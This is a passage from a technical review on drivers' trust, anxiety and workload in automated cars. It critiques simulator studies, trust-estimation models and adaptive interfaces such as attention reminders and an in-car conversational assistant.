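A driver's lasting emotional tendencies can also show up in a takeover. In *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024), 42 drivers watched film clips that put them in a bad mood and then took over in a simulator. Those higher in neuroticism (emotional instability) controlled the car's sideways movement less well. In *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), Hajian, Abedi and colleagues report that these drivers turned the wheel further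 and moved sideways faster.

Hajian and colleagues used software to read older drivers' faces during takeover requests. Five drivers with cognitive impairment showed less arousal and more pleasant expressions than 18 healthy drivers. The impaired drivers may not have grasped the urgency, but impairment can also dull a person's expressions. Even in healthy people, facial expressions are not a reliable sign of feelings. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people reported discomfort when the car cornered and braked, yet the software never detected fear as the dominant expression.

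### Self-esteem, anxiety and trust

In *Scared to Trust?*, Kraus and colleagues proposed that people who think poorly of themselves are more anxious about an unfamiliar car and trust it less for that reason. Before the researchers introduced the automated system, the 47 participants answered questions about self-esteem, symptoms of depression and other traits. They also completed the PANAS and responded to six statements about state anxiety, such as whether they felt calm or tense. They then practised driving by hand, used the system for about five minutes on a simulated motorway and rated their trust in it.

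People who were more anxious beforehand trusted the system less afterwards (r = −0.40, 95% interval −0.62 to −0.13). Negative affect on the PANAS was a much weaker predictor (r = −0.11), perhaps because participants reported so little of it (the average score was 12.6 on a scale that starts at 10).

| Trait | Correlation with anxiety | Correlation with trust | Indirect effect on trust through anxiety (95% interval) |
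|---|---|---|---|
| Depressiveness | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) |
| Self-esteem | −0.61 | 0.37 | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.48) |
| Self-efficacy | −0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.40) |
| External locus of control | 0.32 | −0.22 | −0.13 (−0.36 to 0.01) |

Depressiveness had an indirect effect of −0.19 on trust through anxiety, the product of the coefficients from depressiveness to anxiety (0.47) and from anxiety to trust (−0.41). When Kraus and colleagues put all four traits in one model, only the indirect effect of self-esteem remained significant.

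The models seem to have assumed part of the conclusion. The step from anxiety to trust is −0.41 for all four traits, and a regression of trust on anxiety and the two PANAS scores, with no traits in it, gives the same figure. This implies that the models contained no direct path from a trait to trust, so any influence of self-esteem had to run through feelings. If self-esteem can also predict trust directly, the published correlations give anxiety a coefficient of

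β = (−0.40 + 0.61 × 0.37) / (1 − 0.61²) = −0.28

With 47 people, the p-value is about 0.11. Low self-esteem may still reduce trust by making people anxious, but these data are also compatible with anxiety playing no part.

The result for depressiveness depends heavily on one participant, who scored 37 when the average was 5. This person accounts for about 64% of the variance in depressiveness. Kraus and colleagues had good reason to keep the score, since it was valid and indicated depression, but a sample without such a person could give a very different coefficient.

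### Mistakes that make people anxious

For *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) showed seventy people two recordings of real automated rides. In one, the car could not get through roadworks and received wrong guidance from its remote support team. In the other, it made no mistakes. Beforehand, some participants received information about accidents with automated cars, some about safety benefits, and the rest neither.

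After the recording with errors, average trust was about 3.4 out of 7 and anxiety about 4.4. After the faultless ride, trust was 5.2 and anxiety 3.0. The car's driving affected trust and emotions more than the accident information did, which had clearly lowered trust before the recordings but had no detectable effect on trust or emotions after them.

Avetisyan and colleagues then estimated how much of the errors' effect on trust was due to anxiety. Errors raised anxiety by 1.37 points, and each extra point of anxiety went with 0.24 points less trust when the car's performance was the same. Multiplying the two gives 0.33 points, about 18% of the 1.85-point difference in trust between the two recordings. The same calculation gave 47% for a group of feelings labelled confidence, but that group included feeling "confident" and "secure", which are close to trust itself.

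These percentages also depend on the assumption that feelings come before trust. Participants rated both after each recording, so the same data could be analyzed on the opposite assumption, that errors reduce trust and the loss of trust makes people anxious.

### Discomfort a year later

Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, recorded people's discomfort during drives in a simulator. The 28 participants, aged 20 to 72, pressed a lever on a handset further the more uncomfortable they felt. The handset recorded the lever's position on a scale from 0 to 100, 60 times a second. The wheel and pedals did not work, so participants could only watch, as they would in a driverless taxi. All of them returned a year later.

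In the city, roadworks on a fast road caused the most discomfort, followed by red traffic lights, where people may have wondered whether the car had detected the signal. In another drive, the car approached a slower truck and began braking 12.5 metres behind it in the first year but only 6 metres in the second. Discomfort rose much higher when the car braked at 6 metres.

The participants' ranking from least to most uncomfortable changed little in a year. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.71 for the city drives and 0.82 for the truck drives. Discomfort is a state, but it therefore also reflects something lasting about the person. The stable ranking may partly reflect how people use the lever. Seven participants never pressed it in the first city drive, and four of them did not press it in the city a year later either.

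Before the first drive, participants also rated how much they would trust an automated vehicle's driving abilities. Those with less trust reported more discomfort in all four drives, with correlations from −0.24 to −0.53, but only the correlations for the two city drives were significant.

### Whether anxiety causes distrust

Anxiety may make people distrust a car, but distrust may also make them anxious, and a car that drives badly can cause both. In *Scared to Trust?*, participants rated their anxiety before they knew anything about the system, so its behaviour cannot have caused that anxiety. However, Kraus and colleagues did not measure trust beforehand, so participants may have been anxious because they already distrusted automated cars.

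Kraus and colleagues argue that the only order that makes theoretical sense is for personality to shape feelings and feelings to shape trust. But Beggiato and colleagues measured trust first and discomfort later, and found correlations of similar size. Each study seems to support a different direction, so measuring one thing before the other is not enough to show which causes which. A lasting tendency to worry could also produce both results.

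Experiments that change only the car's driving cannot show whether anxiety causes distrust or the reverse, either. If late braking makes people both more anxious and less trusting, either feeling may have caused the other, or neither may have affected the other. The comparison of the two recordings shows that a car's mistakes cause both feelings, but not how they are connected.

A better test would make half the drivers anxious about something unrelated to the car, for instance by telling them they must give a speech after the ride. The car would behave the same way for every driver. If anxiety causes distrust, the anxious group should trust the car less.

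The closest existing experiment, by Zieger and colleagues, used anger rather than anxiety. Average trust was 4.97 out of 7 in the angry group, 4.75 in the neutral group and 4.61 in the happy group, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The title's claim about happiness and affective trust (trust based on an emotional bond) rests on responses to individual statements, as the total score for affective trust did not differ significantly either. The results may not apply to anxiety, and the study may have missed real effects on trust, since even a robot that got a third of its information wrong did not significantly reduce it.

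Researchers could test the opposite direction, that distrust causes anxiety, by giving half the drivers reasons to distrust the car and measuring anxiety before it moves. Avetisyan and colleagues did something similar when they gave participants information about accidents. This reduced trust but left no detectable difference in anxiety later, which is weak evidence against distrust as the cause. But by then the difference in trust had also disappeared, and the participants were watching a recording, so they were in no danger. Accident statistics can also frighten people directly, so the new study would need to give a reason for distrust that isn't alarming, such as a report that the car often misreads speed signs.

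Researchers could also measure both feelings repeatedly during a drive and estimate two equations:

trust next = a × trust now + b × anxiety now

anxiety next = c × anxiety now + d × trust now

Each score is the difference from that driver's own average, which removes lasting differences between nervous and calm people. A negative b means that trust tends to fall after a driver becomes more anxious than usual, and a negative d means that anxiety tends to rise after trust has fallen. The car's behaviour could still produce a negative b even if anxiety had no effect on trust, because late braking might raise anxiety at once and reduce trust only after the driver has thought about it. The analysis would therefore have to include what the car was doing at each moment.

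Until someone runs such studies, improving how the car drives is a safer way to earn trust than calming the driver. Calming the driver might raise trust without making the car any better, and Peter might then stop braking early in the situations where his car does fail.

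## Estimating a driver's trust and workload from sensor data

Tracking trust during a drive usually means asking people about it repeatedly, which few drivers would tolerate on a commute. A carmaker that wanted a continuous measure would have to infer trust from what the car can record.

Estimating a driver's trust or workload requires inputs, labels and a model. The inputs are signals such as where drivers look, when they take over and how long they spend on other tasks. With extra sensors, they can include heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. The labels are the values the model should reproduce, either questionnaire answers or behaviour such as switching the automation off. The model is the formula or program that turns inputs into an estimate. Researchers fit it to data from drivers for whom they have both inputs and labels.

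Labels are usually scarcer than inputs. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a driving-simulator dataset, contains comfort readings taken 300 times a second with a handheld device and heart rate readings taken once a second. It has one trust answer per event or stretch of road, which participants gave on a console while the car kept driving.

Some inputs no longer reflect the driver's state when the car drives itself. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) describes a system by Caber and colleagues that estimated workload on real roads from steering and braking. In a Level 2 car, those signals would mostly reflect how the software steers and brakes.

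### A running estimate of trust

In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues published a trust estimator for Level 3 cars. Eighty people each completed two simulator drives, searching a screen for a letter Q among Os while the car drove. The car could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so it sounded an alarm and the driver had to take over. Each drive contained 12 such events. For some participants every alarm was correct, while others experienced false alarms, missed obstacles or both.

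After each event, participants stopped and used a five-step scale to report whether their trust had risen or fallen. After each drive, they filled in a trust questionnaire. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues calculated a trust value for every event by working backwards from the questionnaire score, counting each step on the scale as 3 points out of 100. They chose the 3-point value themselves, but report similar results for smaller values.

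The first part of the estimator, the state equation, predicts how trust changes from one event to the next:

trust next = 0.981 × trust now + effect of the event

The effect is +3.36 for a correct alarm, −0.61 for a false alarm and −1.30 for a missed obstacle. A driver whose trust is 60 would move to 62.2 after a correct alarm and to 57.6 after a missed obstacle. The equation doesn't cap trust, so 22 correct alarms in a row would take the same driver past 100, the top of the scale.

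The second part links trust to three things the car can observe:

share of time looking at the other task = 0.00687 × trust

share of time using the automation = 0.00910 × trust

points per second on the other task = 0.00438 × trust

A driver with a trust of 60 should therefore look at the other task 41% of the time. If the driver looks at it less, the trust estimate is probably too high. A Kalman filter, a standard engineering method, calculates how far to correct the estimate by comparing the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the reading.

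Suppose the state equation predicts a trust of 60 with a variance of 100. The driver then looks at the other task only 27.5% of the time, which corresponds to a trust of 40. Glances are an unreliable guide, so this reading has a variance of 300. (Both variances are invented.) The gain is the share of the gap that the filter closes:

gain = 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25

new estimate = 60 + 0.25 × (40 − 60) = 55

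new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 100 = 75

The estimate moves only a quarter of the way towards the reading because the reading is three times as uncertain as the prediction. The variance still falls, since even a poor reading adds some information. The real estimator combines all three readings this way, then applies the state equation again for the next event.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the equations to data from 76 participants and tested them on the other four, one from each alarm condition. The typical error over a drive ranged from 2.7 to 20.7 points out of 100 and averaged 12.5. Testing on new drivers was the right choice, but four is very few. The average error is also hard to judge without knowing how well a constant guess would have done.

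One of the four drivers reported less trust after a false alarm, but then looked at the other task more, used the automation more and scored more points. The trust estimate rose even though the driver's own rating fell. Either the behaviour or the rating was a poor guide to this person's trust, but the data don't show which.

Drivers also differ in lasting habits, such as how much they look at screens, so the researchers gave each participant a personal offset when fitting the equations. A car has no such offset for a new driver, so Azevedo-Sa and colleagues suggest letting the equations adapt to each person during use.

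The method also suits Level 3 much better than Level 2, because its inputs are meant for a driver who is allowed to do something else while the car drives. A Level 2 car should warn a driver who spends 41% of the time on another task, regardless of whether the trust estimate is 60 or 20.

### Predicting when a driver will switch the automation off

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a model that goes one step further and predicts reliance. It follows trust, perceived risk and workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates them every second:

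trust next = a × trust now + b × roadworks + c

"Roadworks" is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form with their own coefficients. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. The model is a hybrid because trust, perceived risk and workload change gradually, while reliance is either on or off. It needs 12 numbers for each driver, nine coefficients and three thresholds.

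For example, take a driver with a trust of 0.60, a threshold of 0.55 and invented coefficients of a = 0.99, b = −0.01 and c = 0.005. After one second of roadworks, trust is

0.99 × 0.60 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.589

After five seconds it is 0.546, just below the threshold, so the model now predicts that the driver will take over unless perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough to keep the automation on.

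Sixteen people drove a simulated Level 3 car through a town with several construction zones, switching the automation on and off as they liked. The automation never made a mistake, though nobody told them this. The simulation paused at some junctions, and the drivers rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. Each driver was modelled separately.

For 13 of the 16 drivers, the models matched at least 80% of the driver's on-off record. Jeevanandam and Jain had fitted the models to these same records, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be on new data. For three of the 13, the model predicted no change during the trip. That prediction was right every second for two of those three, who evidently never switched.

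The researchers then took the seven drivers whose whole trips the model fitted best, refitted it to the first half of each trip and predicted the second half. The predictions were more than 80% accurate for four drivers and 36%, 41% and 67% accurate for the others. An ordinary group of drivers would probably give worse results, because these seven were chosen partly by how well the model fitted the half it later predicted. In the best case, the model used about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings to predict all three of one driver's takeovers in the second half.

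Trust, perceived risk or both affected how much most participants relied on the automation, but workload affected only one participant's reliance. Jeevanandam and Jain suspect that workload mattered so little because participants had nothing to do besides supervising the car.

The 2026 version estimates a range for each state instead of a single value. The range widens from second to second as uncertainty grows. It narrows when the driver answers a question. It also narrows when the driver switches the automation on or off, because that choice rules out some combinations of trust, risk and workload. If no combination fits, the program refits the model after the driver's next answer.

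Of the 20 people in this second study, Jeevanandam and Jain excluded two who crashed and three who never switched the automation on or off during the first part of the trip. They predicted when the rest would rely on the automation later in the same trip and scored the predictions by AUC. This is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of automation use to a random moment when the automation was on than to a random moment when it was off, so guessing would score 0.5.

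The average AUC was 0.74 for predictions 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for 60 seconds. A particle filter, a more conventional probabilistic method, scored 0.72 and 0.76. Individual drivers' scores varied with a standard deviation of more than 0.2, so the small gap at 15 seconds could be due to chance. The calculation uses the actual positions of the roadworks ahead, which a real car would need to get from a map, and it still needs occasional answers from the driver.

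### Believers, oscillators and disbelievers

Sorting drivers into a few types might be quicker than fitting a model to each one. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) looked for such types among 70 students in a Level 3 simulator. The car asked each student eight times to take over. In one group every request was justified, in another four were false alarms, and in the third the car missed four hazards. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds while playing Tetris.

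The researchers described each student with 48 numbers, covering personality, feelings about automated cars, trust before and during the drive, and which version of the car the student had experienced. They used k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is close to their own group's average. The table shows each of the three groups' average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

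| Profile | Students | General tendency to trust such cars | Trust before the drive | Trust during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The oscillators started with the most trust, but their trust rose and fell with recent events, while the believers started with less and grew more trusting. Anyone using a questionnaire before the first drive to predict which group would be most trusting during it would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

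The groups differed most clearly in their feelings about the cars. On the same 0-to-1 scale, believers expected to feel much less anxious (0.38) than oscillators (0.66) or disbelievers (0.70). General nervousness was almost identical in all three groups (0.57, 0.57 and 0.56), consistent with the weak link between neuroticism and trust in larger samples.

Avetisyan and colleagues report that disbelievers were less agreeable than oscillators, the only Big Five difference they report. They give a p-value of 0.033, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.09, which is not significant. The difference came mainly from one statement, about tending to find fault with others, on which disbelievers scored 0.62 and the other two groups just under 0.40. The p-value for that statement was 0.015, which would not be significant after correcting for the ten personality statements tested.

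All these comparisons are also circular. The clustering used the students' answers to form groups that differ, so ordinary significance tests on the same answers exaggerate the differences. Even random answers would produce three groups with "significant" differences.

The same problem affects the study's main result. A second program could assign students to their profiles with 89% accuracy, using the same answers that had defined the profiles. This shows that the grouping is easy to reproduce, but not that a profile predicts when a driver will take over.

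The profiles partly reflect how the car behaved, as well as the type of person. Students whose car had missed four hazards had good reason to be disbelievers. The version of the car a student had experienced was the most useful single item for assigning them to a profile. It gave 60% accuracy on its own, compared with 44% from calling everyone a believer.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and gaze

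Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, used the same kind of experiment to predict trust from physiological measurements. Students wore a heart sensor on one ear, skin electrodes on one foot and an eye tracker. Programs used the 25 seconds of measurements before each trust rating to predict whether it would be at least 5 out of 10 ("trust") or lower ("distrust"). The best program combined many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

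The headline result is an F1 score of 89.1%. F1 combines precision, the share of "trust" verdicts that were right, with recall, the share of trust ratings that the program found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The data contained 1,745 trust ratings and 484 distrust ratings. A program that always predicted "trust" would have a precision of 78.3% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 87.8%. Using the sensor data improved on this F1 by little more than one percentage point.

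The published precision and recall also imply that the program recognised only about 150 of the 484 distrust ratings, or 31%. When Ayoub and colleagues trained and tested it on equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals therefore contain information about the ratings, but the headline figure is misleading about how much.

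Some of that information may reflect who the student is rather than how much they trust the car. The analysis covered 37 students with about 60 ratings each. Ayoub and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth. They do not report keeping each student's ratings in the same part. If they divided the ratings at random, the training data included around 54 ratings from each student in the test.

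### New drivers and familiar ones

A program can use heart rate to recognise a driver more easily than to measure workload. In *What's on your mind?* (2022), a workload study with 45 participants, the average rose from 77.5 beats per minute during an easy memory exercise to 83.0 during a hard one, but the standard deviation was about 13 beats or more at every level. One driver's heart may therefore beat faster at rest than another's does during a hard task. If a driver usually gives the same workload rating, the program can get most answers right just by recognising that driver. The researchers avoided this problem by never using the same participant for both training and testing.

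*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) measures how large the error can be. In six sets of brain recordings, programs scored between 69% and 100% on recordings from people who were also in the training data, but did no better than chance on new people.

Testing a model on a driver whose data was used to train it is legitimate if the car will also have earlier data from its driver. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) reports tests on both familiar and new drivers, and describes the familiar-driver test as suitable for "a calibrated, known individual". That could fit a private car whose only driver is willing to answer questions for a week, but not a hire car that has a new driver every few days. Even with a familiar driver, the test data should come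 from a later trip than the training data, because two readings taken 25 seconds apart are so similar that training on one and testing on the other proves little.

| Estimator | What it predicts | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | Trust rating | 4 new drivers | Typical error of 2.7 to 20.7 points out of 100 |
| Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025 | Automation on or off | Second half of the same trip, 7 selected drivers | Over 80% accurate for 4 of them |
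| Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026 | Automation on or off | Later part of the same trip | Average AUC of 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Trust profile | Students whose answers had helped define the profiles | 89% accurate |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Trust or distrust | No separation by driver reported | 81.6% accurate, against 78.3% for always answering "trust" |

Only the first of these clearly tested whether the estimator works for a stranger. None was tried on a real road.

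### Large neural models

Vision-language models, which are large neural networks that take in images and produce text, might help with the shortage of labelled driver data because they have already been trained on huge numbers of images. Two studies from June 2026 tested them on drivers, but neither estimated trust.

In *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models to describe what drivers were doing in video recordings. None could reliably describe the finer details. A model that the researchers trained further on detailed descriptions did better, including on a second collection of recordings. Such a model could give an estimator a better account of how drivers spend their time, which is one of its more useful inputs.

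Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, tried to recognise when a situation places high demands on the driver. The large models they tested were far too slow to run continuously and were not consistently more accurate than a small network built for this task. The small network combines camera images with heart rate and skin conductance and takes about 3 milliseconds per decision.

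A program that estimates a driver's workload from sensor data missed 17.4% of high-demand moments when used alone. Qiu and colleagues added a second program that checks whether each estimate is reliable, withholds those that aren't, and triggers a precautionary intervention instead. This reduced missed moments to about 5%. However, withholding an estimate leaves the driver's state unidentified, and every intervention adds an interruption. The settings that worked on average also did not work for the groups of data on which the system performed worst.

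Another limitation is that Qiu and colleagues labelled demand as high or low according to the driving scenario, so the labels describe the demands of the situation rather than the driver's workload. Their checks suggest that the network still learned more than which scenario the driver was in.

### What the labels measure

A better network would not remove the main difficulty with trust, which is that most estimators learn to reproduce questionnaire answers. Those answers have only a weak and inconsistent link to what drivers do. Suppose an estimate correlates 0.80 with questionnaire scores, and the scores correlate 0.20 with how late drivers react to a failure. If the estimate is linked to reactions only through what the questionnaire measures, its correlation with them is

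0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

It would then account for less than 3% of the differences in reaction time, however good it looked against the questionnaire.

Sensor readings and questionnaires can also respond to different things. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 13 people supervise a simulated car that drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. Trust scores fell clearly after the aggressive drive but hardly at all after the hesitant one. The number of long looks at one spot rose from 115 to 201 in the hesitant drive, but only to 134 in the aggressive one. Hesitant driving takes longer, which gives people more time for long looks, but an estimator that treated these looks as a sign of distrust would have wrongly identified the hesitant drive as the one people trusted least.

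A program trained on drivers' behaviour doesn't need questionnaires. If gaze predicts late reactions, for example, the program can learn that link without estimating trust. But most trips contain no failure to learn from, while a driver can give a trust rating at any time. Behaviour alone also doesn't reveal the driver's reasons.

Researchers could test whether the trust estimate is useful by predicting new drivers' reactions from gaze and past behaviour alone, then adding the estimate and checking whether the predictions improve. Jeevanandam and Jain came closest to this test by predicting reliance, but every method they compared used trust, perceived risk and workload. None used the simpler rule that a driver who switched the automation off at the last roadworks will do so at the next.

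## Interfaces that adapt to the driver's current state

An interface that adapts to the driver's state changes what it shows, says or allows in response to changes in the car's estimate of that state. For example, it might hold back a phone call while the driver merges into heavy traffic and put the call through once she has settled into a lane.

Settings and ordinary warnings do not adapt to the driver's current state. If a driver sets the following distance to 6, it stays at 6 however tired or tense she becomes. A collision warning that sounds whenever the car ahead is too close depends on the traffic, so an attentive driver and a distracted one hear it at the same moment.

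An adaptive interface changes how the driver behaves, then adapts again to that changed behaviour. Suppose a car treats a nudge of the steering wheel as a sign of attention and stops warning Marta each time she nudges it. She will learn to nudge the wheel, and the car will rate her as more attentive while she goes on answering messages.

An adaptive interface improves trust calibration only if it moves a driver's trust closer to what the car can do. Tom trusts his car too much at roadworks, while Peter probably trusts his too little in slow queues. An interface that raised everyone's trust would help Peter but make Tom's overtrust worse.

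### Attention reminders and lockouts

Most Level 2 cars have attention reminders. A sensor in the steering wheel, a camera or both check whether the driver seems engaged. If not, the car displays a message, then adds sounds or vibration if the driver doesn't respond. If there is still no response, some cars slow down and lock the driver out of the assistance system. This is a simple form of adaptation because the warnings depend on what the driver is doing, though the rule is usually the same for every driver.

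Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, analysed 3,858 attention reminders from the month-long IIHS trial with 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot. The cars measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel, although they also had a camera facing the driver. The first reminder silently showed a small picture of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light on the central screen. It could last about 15 seconds before the car added a tone. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

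| Week | Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, escalated reminders per mile had fallen by 64%, while silent ones had risen by 26%. Drivers had learned how long they could let go of the wheel and how to respond before the car made a noise. In the seconds around silent reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Once a reminder ended, drivers who let go again did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

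The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% during it, because many turned to the central screen. In about half the cases where the video showed their hands, drivers had been touching the wheel before the reminder appeared. The sensor could not detect a hand that rested on the wheel without turning it. IIHS president David Harkey warned that such a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

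Lockouts became rarer, but one driver had 12 of the 16, so the drop may mostly reflect one person's learning. The trial also had no group without reminders. The Volvo drivers had become more distracted as they got used to their system, and some of the Tesla drivers' growing ease may also have come from getting used to theirs. Mueller and colleagues examined only the time around reminders, so they could not tell whether distraction increased over whole trips.

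The reminders probably shortened the longest lapses, which is a safety benefit, but there is no sign that they improved calibration. Drivers learned when the car would warn them, but not necessarily where it would fail. A driver could answer every reminder within two seconds and still expect the car to follow the right lines through roadworks. The study didn't measure trust, so it can't show whether trust rose.

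Mueller and colleagues suggest that the car could take account of how often a driver has recently triggered reminders, how far they escalated and what the driver did afterwards. For instance, after three silent reminders in ten minutes, Marta's car might sound a tone immediately. At 120 km/h, skipping a 15-second silent stage would make the tone sound 500 metres earlier. Both this idea and the best way to end the sequence still need testing. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its driver isn't responding becomes an obstacle like those the two BlueCruise cars hit.

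### Holding back information

A car can also adapt by ranking its messages by urgency and postponing the less urgent ones when its software estimates that the driver's workload is high. While Ines merges, it can delay a service reminder and a suggested podcast, but it must still give a collision warning immediately.

Errors in the workload estimate would make the car silent at the wrong times. Suppose workload is high for 5 minutes of a 100-minute trip, and the software detects 80% of that time but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would hold back messages for

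0.80 × 5 + 0.10 × 95 = 13.5 minutes

The driver would be busy for only 4 of those 13.5 minutes, or 30%. Delaying a podcast matters little. But roadworks raise the driver's workload just when she most needs to know that the car can't read the lane markings, so postponing that message would make the automation more dangerous. She might also take the silence to mean that all was well.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of adaptation with a computerised decision aid. They modelled how users' trust and workload changed while using the aid, and varied the amount and usefulness of the information it gave them. They compared three ways of varying the information against an aid that didn't adapt, and found that adjusting the information could improve the joint performance of person and machine.

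How well a person and a system perform together is a better test of trust calibration than a trust score, because people who follow bad advice do worse however much they trust it. But the experiment varied the information with both trust and workload, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of telling a busy person less. It also doesn't show that the method would work at 120 km/h, where a driver can't stop to read a longer explanation.

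### Explanations and uncertainty displays

A car could try to correct miscalibrated trust directly. If the driver seemed to trust it too much, the car could indicate when it was uncertain, for example by announcing that the lane markings ahead are unclear. If the driver seemed to trust it too little, the car could explain what it had detected and what it was about to do. Tom would get a message about the car's uncertainty before roadworks, and Peter would get an explanation of its actions in a slow queue.

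The software needs to estimate both its own reliability and the driver's trust to choose between them. The reliability estimate may be wrong at the worst moment. If Tom's car wrongly concluded that it had read the temporary markings, it would reassure him when he should take over.

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested when a car should explain its actions. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated Level 4 car, with three unexpected events per drive. In one drive the car explained nothing. In another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for instance that it was slowing down because an oversized vehicle was blocking the road. In a third it explained each action within a second after taking it, and in the fourth it announced its plan and asked for permission.

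Participants gave significantly higher trust ratings when the explanation came before the action than when there was no explanation (p = 0.013), a later explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). The average rating for the two drives with early and late explanations did not differ significantly from the rating for the drive with none, so explaining was not enough in itself. Neither anxiety (p = 0.67) nor workload (p = 0.09) differed significantly between the four drives.

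The timing of the explanation may not account for all of the difference in trust. According to the published list, each kind of drive had its own events. The car that explained itself afterwards had to avoid a truck that stopped abruptly, while the car that explained itself beforehand encountered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police vehicle. People may trust a car less after a sudden obstacle, whatever explanation it gives. An early explanation also warns the driver seconds before the car brakes or turns, and a simple chime might have done the same.

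The experiment raised trust but didn't test whether drivers' trust matched the car's reliability. The simulated car always acted reasonably, so drivers were not wrong to trust it more, and nobody took over. The results don't show whether explanations would help drivers recognise when a car was about to go wrong. Every driver received the same explanations, so the study supports a fixed design (explain first) more than an adaptive one.

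Some earlier experiments that Du et al. review came closer to testing calibration. Beller et al. and Helldin et al. found that drivers who saw how uncertain the car was knew its limits better and trusted it more. Körber et al. had a car explain its takeover requests afterwards. This did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they understood the system better. If they were right, the explanations were useful even though a trust questionnaire would have shown no benefit.

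Koo and colleagues found that drivers felt most positive when the car explained only why it was acting, but drove most safely when it explained both why and how. They drove least safely when it described only how. A carmaker that chose messages by customer satisfaction could therefore choose one that leads to less safe driving.

Even when drivers report the right amount of trust, their behaviour may lag behind. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' trust ratings came to match the simulated car's real performance, whatever they had been led to expect at first, but their behaviour still reflected those first expectations. An interface that adjusted its explanations to trust ratings would have stopped adjusting them even though drivers' behaviour had not caught up.

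Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, found that the harm wrong explanations do to riders' trust depends on the driving situation, and argues that cars should vary how they communicate accordingly. This is a reason to adapt explanations to the road as well as to the driver. Adapting to the road may be easier, because the car already has sensors pointed at it.

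### Conversational assistants

A single conversational assistant built on a large language model can remind, explain, chat or stay silent, and drivers don't have to memorise commands to use it. However, it also takes up some of the driver's attention, which it is meant to protect.

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measured how demanding Google's Gemini Live is to use while driving. Two of the five authors work at Google. The researchers recruited 32 drivers in Maryland to reach a target of 24, and had them drive an ordinary car manually on public roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In a detection-response task, the drivers also pressed a switch whenever a small device on their collarbone vibrated. More missed vibrations indicated a higher workload.

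Drivers missed 28.7% of the vibrations when they were only following a map on the screen. They missed 43.0% during longer conversations with Gemini, 44.5% during brief exchanges with it and 43.1% during hands-free phone calls. They missed 52.3% during a deliberately hard exercise, checking sums while memorising words. They did not miss more vibrations as conversations went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes. Their glances at the screen averaged well under two seconds.

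Monk and colleagues conclude that the assistant is about as demanding as a hands-free call and that this supports its safe use. The comparison with calls is convincing, but the difference between brief exchanges and the memory exercise was not statistically significant, so short questions may be harder than they seem.

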